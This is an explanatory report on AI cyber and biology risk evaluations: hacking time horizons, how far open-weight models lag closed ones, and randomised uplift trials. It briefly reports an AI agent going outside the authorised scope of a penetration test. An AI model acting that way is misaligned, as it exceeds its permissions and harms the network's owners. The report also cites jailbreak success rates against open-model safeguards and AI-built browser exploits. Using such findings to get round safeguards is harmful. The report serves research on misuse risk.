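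AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% threshold for hacking. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). AISI timed experts on just over a third of the suite's tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

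The measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks are chosen and whose completion times are used. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used *Cyber Apocalypse*, a public hacking contest held in March 2025, and found a 50% horizon of about one hour of a median participant's effort. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) used five benchmarks and experts' times, and found a horizon of about six minutes. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a median contestant is slower than an expert and the contest's AI teams had built agents specially for it.

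The broadest public estimate for hacking comes from a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Peters, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, describes it as an extension of METR's method. According to Import AI (2026), the study used seven benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for the best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, lagged the closed models by 5.7 months, so if the recent trend applies, its horizon was about half that of the leaders.

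These horizons depend heavily on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says that they re-ran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the increase may come from having a second try.

The three-hour figure is out of date, and AISI's suite is now also too easy to measure the best models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token cap, and without the cap success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Before that, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but Mythos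 Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend.

### Turning a gap into months

A lag in months measures how long ago the leading models performed as well as the trailing model does now. If the leaders improve steadily, the lag is the gap in points divided by their monthly gain. A ten-point gap is five months when the leaders gain two points a month and ten months when they gain one. The lag can therefore shrink because the leaders sped up, even if the trailing model is still the same number of points behind.

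Since progress comes in jumps, analysts often compare dates instead. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, sets thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 4.3 months for each threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 was the first open one.

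Small errors in a score can move such a date by months. In Epoch AI's general capability index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Kimi's lag is about eight months if we match it with GPT-5 and five if we match it with Gemini. The index's uncertainty interval for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so we can't tell from the score alone which match is better.

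A lag measured this way also covers only the levels that open models have already reached. A five-month lag today therefore doesn't mean that an open model will match today's best closed model in five months.

### Why the estimates differ

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate of four months on general capability, dated May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to GLM-5.3. The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

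| Estimate | What was tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | average of leading models | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index | average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
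| Barry, October 2026 | cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months reflects results on two kinds of task, not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a single program, and a model almost seven months older on attacks on simulated networks, which require a long sequence of steps. The four-month gap held at all four levels of difficulty, so a surplus of easy tasks does not explain it. AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

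*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, supports the second explanation, at least for Kimi K3. It found that the remaining gap lay less in knowledge of hacking than in keeping a long operation going reliably. The lag therefore depends on how much reliability one requires. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3 has caught up if one success is enough, but it still lags if a model must succeed in most attempts.

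Epoch AI's two figures for 2026 come from related methods, so they probably differ because of the subjects they cover. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building exploits. Closed models made an unusually large jump in this skill, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was also Kimi K3's weak point. The four-month figure covers many subjects and averages several months of releases, whereas the cyber figure describes one model.

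The Decoder offers another hypothesis for why the lag is longer in hacking. Some open models may catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models. Open models trained this way would learn less about hacking from closed models whose safeguards block answers about it.

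The choice of release date accounts for another month or so. Mythos 5 came out in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Kimi's weights in November, so Kimi was four or five months behind. The November date matters more for misuse, because people could remove the safeguards only once they had the weights. An analyst must also decide whether the frontier includes models available only to selected users, as Mythos Preview was at first.

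The evidence is less clear on whether the lag is growing. AISI's figures for hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had grown since January 2025. These results can all be true of different skills, and a one-month change is small compared with the differences between methods.

### Which benchmarks the developer picks

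DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's estimated lag can depend on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI used its own benchmark suite and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. AISI's results fall between those two lags or close to the longer one. The model was five months behind on narrow hacking tasks, and on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model for hacking even when new.

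A developer can produce such a difference without cheating. Suppose a model is two months behind on half of all benchmarks and fourteen months behind on the other half. Its average lag is eight months, but a report that covers only the first half will show a lag of two months.

Training can widen the difference further if developers leave test questions in the training data or keep adjusting a model until it does well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of this difference may arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on processors it rented itself and checked for errors by reproducing the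 developer's score on one benchmark.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation either, because DeepSeek also did poorly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which come from a public training site. For marginal risk, the eight-month figure is better evidence of general ability than the two-month one, but neither measures hacking ability. AISI's figure of five months or more is more relevant to that.

### Does a lag give defenders time to prepare?

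AISI argues that the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before the same abilities circulate without safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, most of them writing for a competitor of Z.ai, judged it similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits.

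Some weeks after that release, Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) concluded that little had visibly changed and that releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been more or less fine. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept this view but was "nervous about it". A quiet first month is weak evidence, because it could mean that the preparation worked, that the ability was less dangerous than people feared, or that attackers had not yet learned to use it.

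The argument assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model during the lag. Fasano and colleagues found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of the Claude models they tested. This supports the assumption for unsophisticated attackers, but it doesn't show what a patient or well-funded group could do. The lag doesn't protect defenders against a group that can get past the closed model's safeguards.

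After someone finds a flaw, the developer still has to write a correction and users have to install it, and a published correction can reveal the flaw to attackers before users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in the Firefox browser. Using only information that was public at the time, the model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparatory research, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

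Defenders who use the lag to publish thousands of fixes may give attackers new openings if the fixes reach users slowly. Preparation can still help, even given the Firefox result, because the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

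Lower prices can also shorten the lag. AISI compared models under equal token limits, but attackers budget in money. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed 97% of the time. Real runs are less independent, and repetition doesn't help if a model always stalls at the same step.

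Longer runs may help more than repeated ones. In the Lyptus study, using five times as many tokens multiplied GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon by 3.4. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, which is more than GLM-5's lag. If open models gained as much from extra tokens, someone willing to pay for them could make up the lag. But AISI found that the newest models benefit most from large token budgets, so an older or weaker open model would probably gain less.

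The last assumption is that the next jump will spread as slowly as earlier ones did. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, after a lag within the range of earlier ones. The extrapolation held in this one case, but a defender who plans around an average lag should still expect to be late about half the time.

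The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If horizons double every eight months, a five-month lag means the leading models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the same lag means tasks about 2.1 times as long, so defenders have the same five months to prepare for a larger change.

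## Controlled experiments in biology: high test scores and mixed results in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but nobody knew whether they could help a beginner carry out an experiment. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, according to an essay for METR by a co-author of the trial that later tested whether AI helps beginners.

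The 94% is o3's rank among people, not the share of questions it got right. The questions are hard partly because each lists several statements and the test-taker must pick out exactly the true ones. Random guessing on a question with four statements succeeds one time in 16. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts averaged 21.1% on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't require images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

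While models still scored below experts on such tests, developers could use the low scores to help rule out serious risk. High scores don't establish that the risk is serious, because a model may know things that a novice can't draw out of it or put into practice. To test whether a model helps people, researchers can randomly assign access to it and compare how the two groups perform. People often call this a human uplift study, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing the study by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison instead. Biology trials differ in all four, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

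### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, who were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that stop dangerous answers.

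Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used unconnected, low-risk materials. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome.

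| Outcome | Internet group | Model group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

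Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four in the model group. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect.

The evidence of a benefit is strongest for cell culture, where the model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This result needs some caution because the researchers tested only for improvement and did not correct for testing several tasks. The comparison also left out people who had dropped out, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

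Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has usually completed the earlier ones. In a statistical analysis that allowed for this, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

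### What four successes against five can rule out

With so few successes, the main result depends heavily on luck. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. But far fewer people succeeded than they expected. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. So even if models had doubled the odds, a trial like this one would probably have found no significant effect.

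The trial excludes different effects depending on whether we measure them in percentage points or as ratios. In percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. That excludes both the 21.6-point gain in the researchers' plan and the gain that most forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

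As a ratio, though, 27% to 12% is 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, as is the planned ratio of 2.15. A true rise from 4% to 9% would fit the data. The trial therefore gives good evidence that forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish within eight weeks and how many extra successes models would produce, but much weaker evidence about the multiplier. This distinction matters for marginal risk because real attackers might have longer than eight weeks. If more of them could eventually succeed unaided, the same multiplier would produce more extra successes.

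Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which calculates how probable each possible effect size is, given the results and some starting assumptions. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, which let them use the frequent successes in cell culture to help estimate the effect on tasks where success was rarer. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that models helped. For a new, similar task, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

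The observed ratio for the core tasks was below 1, but the pooled estimate is above 1 because the analysis draws on the tasks where the model group did better. Pooling is reasonable if models help with all laboratory work in roughly similar ways. The pooled estimate deserves less weight if cloning poses different problems from growing cells, especially since the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Either way, these models seem unlikely to improve novices' laboratory work by a large amount, such as fourfold on a typical task.

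### Novices answering questions at a computer

The other large study found almost as much improvement, but on different work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered benchmark questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, typically did one longer task each, with a time limit of up to 13 hours.

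Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with models, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%.

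Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The novices had the advantage of more time, with up to 90 minutes for each question compared with 15 to 30 for the experts. The experts also worked without models, so the results don't show how a novice with a model compares with an expert who has one.

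On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than novices using models. Models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants had found questions from that exam posted online in full, which may explain part of the assisted novices' lead.

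The study has weaknesses that probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. Most of the question-answering results come from the same ten people. They knew which condition they were in, and most were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues cite the lack of a bonus as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also gave participants little reason to persist when they had only a search engine. Still, lack of effort is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 28%.

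### Why both results can be true

In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 80% of the participants who had access to models asked a model directly for the answer to a key question. A novice who copies a good answer gets full marks without understanding it. In the laboratory, the model can't grow the cells, so the novice has to turn its advice into physical work, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem to the model.

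The internet groups also had very different amounts of time. Someone with 90 minutes to answer a specialist question may never find the right source. Hong and colleagues' participants had up to 156 hours, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models may help most when the obstacle is finding information, and less once people have a good source and time to study it. One result from the computer study fits this explanation. On a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the model group no longer had an advantage. It scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

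The completion rate for a project with several stages can also hide improvements in individual stages. In the laboratory trial's model group, 53 people succeeded at cell culture, 14 at virus production and 12 at cloning, but only four succeeded at all three.

Many people concluded from the trial that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that this was only part of the explanation. They reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for cloning, the task on which the model group did slightly worse.

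The first step in cloning was to choose materials and a method, which required no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work. But many had requested several options, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

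They therefore attribute part of the low success rate to the models, which frequently gave wrong advice. The 41% is an upper estimate of how well people did at the bench, because some of those with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. But the finding changes how we should read the gap between benchmark and laboratory, because the models failed at a computational step of the kind they were supposed to be good at. The trial's planners had expected models to help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%.

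This weakness probably didn't show up in benchmarks because experts write the questions, with the right terms and the information needed for an answer. Novices may leave out something essential and then fail to recognise a bad reply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and responded better to poor questions. They think a new trial could show more uplift. That seems plausible, but better advice is not yet evidence that more people would succeed.

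Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But 93% of that group failed to complete the three core tasks, even though the trial supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Inexperience was a serious obstacle over eight weeks, but the trial does not show how much of that obstacle would remain after a year.

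Developers have begun building benchmarks that look more like daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. It uses raw data because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of real results. Scores on these tasks should be more informative about a model's advice, but they don't measure whether a person can use that advice.

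### Planning trials and trials with experts

In most of the smaller trials, participants wrote plans or answered questions about a biological attack. The results vary with the model's age and the participants' expertise.

In a 2024 study at RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without models. People using one model scored slightly below the group that had only the internet, and people using another scored slightly above it. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the accuracy of answers was 0.88 points higher with the model for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

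Anthropic's trials of newer models found larger effects. In 2025, novices using a model wrote somewhat better plans, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, PhD biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as a group with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, experts using Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully workable.

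As on ExploitBench, partial credit can raise the average without any complete successes. The higher average is useful evidence that models improve planning, but it doesn't show how many more plans would succeed. Anthropic has still used planning trials, among other evidence, to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be.

Trials in real laboratories are rarer, and most are tiny. In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested ten novices on a standard laboratory exercise and found signs of a benefit that were not statistically significant. A trial that small was unlikely to produce a significant result. If ten people are split evenly and nobody succeeds without a model, at least four of the five people with one must succeed for the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided test.

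There is fairly good evidence that recent models improve written plans, but still little evidence about who benefits most. OpenAI's trial found larger gains for experts than for novices, though the differences could be due to chance. Anthropic also found larger effects for experts, but those results came from later models as well as different participants, so expertise may not explain the difference. Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat. Those who used models did slightly worse, partly because the models invented convincing falsehoods, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

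### Results that age

By the time a trial's results appear, people are using newer models. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to the METR essay. Participants received some of them, but GPT-5 arrived with only about two weeks left. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about models from late 2026.

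Some of the trial's findings last longer. Later researchers can use the 6.6% success rate without AI as a baseline. Experts disagreed widely before the trial about what this rate would be. It may change slowly, as long as future novices and internet resources remain similar. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, with developers continuing to benchmark each new model in between.

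The essay suggests that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people spent more than a year on the project. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The essay also acknowledges that its proposal is more limited for open-weight models, which developers can't recall, so the trial would have to come before release. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards.

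Until someone repeats the trial, people can only guess how much has changed. After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7% for the model group in a 2026 repeat, with half of the predictions between 6% and 7.5%. This close agreement doesn't make the forecast precise, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, before allowing for any improvement in the models. The forecasters made only small changes to their estimates of the risk of a large epidemic.

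### Are novices the right people to test?

There are so many novices that if models gave even a small fraction of them the skills to do harm, the number of capable attackers could rise sharply. But someone with laboratory training starts much closer to success, and can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

It matters which group researchers study. Suppose a model doubles everyone's chance of success. A thousand novices whose chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2% would produce one extra success on average, while ten trained biologists whose chance rises from 20% to 40% would produce two. A trial of a hundred novices would probably see no successes with or without the model, and researchers might conclude that the model made no difference.

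The METR essay accepts that the laboratory trial directly tested only one kind of threat, a novice trying to do unfamiliar laboratory work. The trial's results therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about the threat from experts. The essay recommends that researchers pilot trials with experts now, including teams that use AI to design something new. These trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the research itself may produce dangerous knowledge.

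### Participants who use the models poorly

A trial measures the combination of a model and its user, so unskilled users can make a model seem less helpful than it could be. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group given models never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people often did worse than the models would have done alone, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

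Hong and colleagues did not find that people who used the models more were more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the idea that participants just needed to ask more questions. The interval for the effect of heavier use runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit, and people may have asked more questions because they were struggling. The measure of use also doesn't capture how well people used the models.

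A trial with ordinary users is more realistic than one with perfect users when the attacker is someone acting alone with little preparation, who would also use the model imperfectly. For a determined group that practises for months, or one that uses software built by others to get better results from the same model, the trial probably gives closer to a lower estimate of how much the model would help. Models that cope better with badly worded questions would also narrow the difference between skilled and unskilled users, even if their benchmark scores barely changed.

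### When models refuse to answer

Refusals can distort results in either direction. RAND used public versions of the models it tested, which sometimes declined to help, so its study measured safeguards and ability together. OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions, and Active Site switched off the classifiers. Those two trials are better evidence of what the models could contribute than of what the public versions would have contributed at the time.

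Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards did little to stop their participants, since 89.6% of those with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. But some of these people may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. The automated labelling was also unreliable. It recorded a refusal by a model for 25% of the participants in the model condition and for 22% in the internet condition, where people had no models.

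The tasks may have been unlikely to trigger refusals. The Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a model that readily answers its questions might still refuse an openly malicious request. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models alone on the virology design task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the average understates the models' ability. For a closed model, an assessor needs results with the safeguards on and evidence of how easily people can get around them. For an open-weight model, results with the safeguards off are more relevant.

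## Studies of people using AI for hacking and programming

Hacking trials need no laboratory, because participants can attack practice computers and researchers can check at once whether an attack worked. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report a trial that RAND ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026 to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. The 157 participants were novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in security. RAND randomly gave half of them access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

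The participants attempted three complete attacks, each split into a series of questions. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Most of the effects on completion were not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily miss an 18-point effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With completion rates near 50%, the 95% interval would extend about 22 points either side of the estimate. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. That difference is 13 points, and its interval would extend about 31 points either side because it combines the errors of four groups.

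AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Such help could affect risk mainly by increasing how many people try an attack and how often they try.

Half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up requests. The refusals took up time that someone could save by running an open-weight model without safeguards.

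### Timing only the people who finish

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The figures may also be biased, because they exclude everyone who failed to finish, and AI can change who finishes.

Suppose ten novices have eight hours for a challenge. Without AI they would need 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 12, 14, 20, 20 and 20 hours, so four finish, in an average of 3.5 hours. If AI halves everyone's time, seven finish, in an average of about 3.6 hours. Someone who timed only the finishers would conclude that AI had no effect on speed, because the three extra finishers are slow and pull up the average.

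The bias can also go the other way. If AI gave quick people a shortcut but misled slow people until they gave up, the finishers would look fast even though many people had done worse. In RAND's trial, more novices finished the easiest attack with AI, so the first bias seems more likely, and 2.2 may be an underestimate. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting everyone and measuring how long it takes half of each group to finish. In the example, half the group finishes within five hours with AI, while fewer than half finish within the eight hours without it.

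### From chatbots to agents

RAND's participants used the models as chatbots and had to carry out the attacks themselves. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on its own (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung. One model saved time by building on an earlier model's break-in, so not every run was a fresh attempt.

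For challenges like these, a novice now mostly needs to know how to install and start the program. RAND's completion rates are therefore a poor guide to what novices can do with the tools of late 2026. But the challenges had no active defenders, and the retest involved no novices.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with a larger target, in which 40 people carried out a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a network. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network, most of which was not directly reachable from outside. Experts then scored each proven weakness from 1 to 8 for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

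| Outcome | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Went outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI raised the share of people who got into the internal network from 15% to 65%. With only 20 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

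The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI but never got into the internal network, so a high total score can come from many weaknesses in the outer part of a network. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and models together got further than either could easily get alone. The comparison with the agent is weak evidence for this, because an agent that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing in a single run.

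Several differences could explain why this trial found a clear effect and RAND's did not. Yu and colleagues' participants had an agent and a newer model, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused during authorised testing. Participants also received credit for each weakness, whereas RAND mainly measured whether participants finished a whole attack.

It is unclear whether beginners or experts gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, but less skilled teams did worse, which is the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. Neither result is strong, because RAND's difference could be due to chance and the contest did not randomly assign teams to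 use AI. The less skilled teams that used it may have been weaker to begin with.

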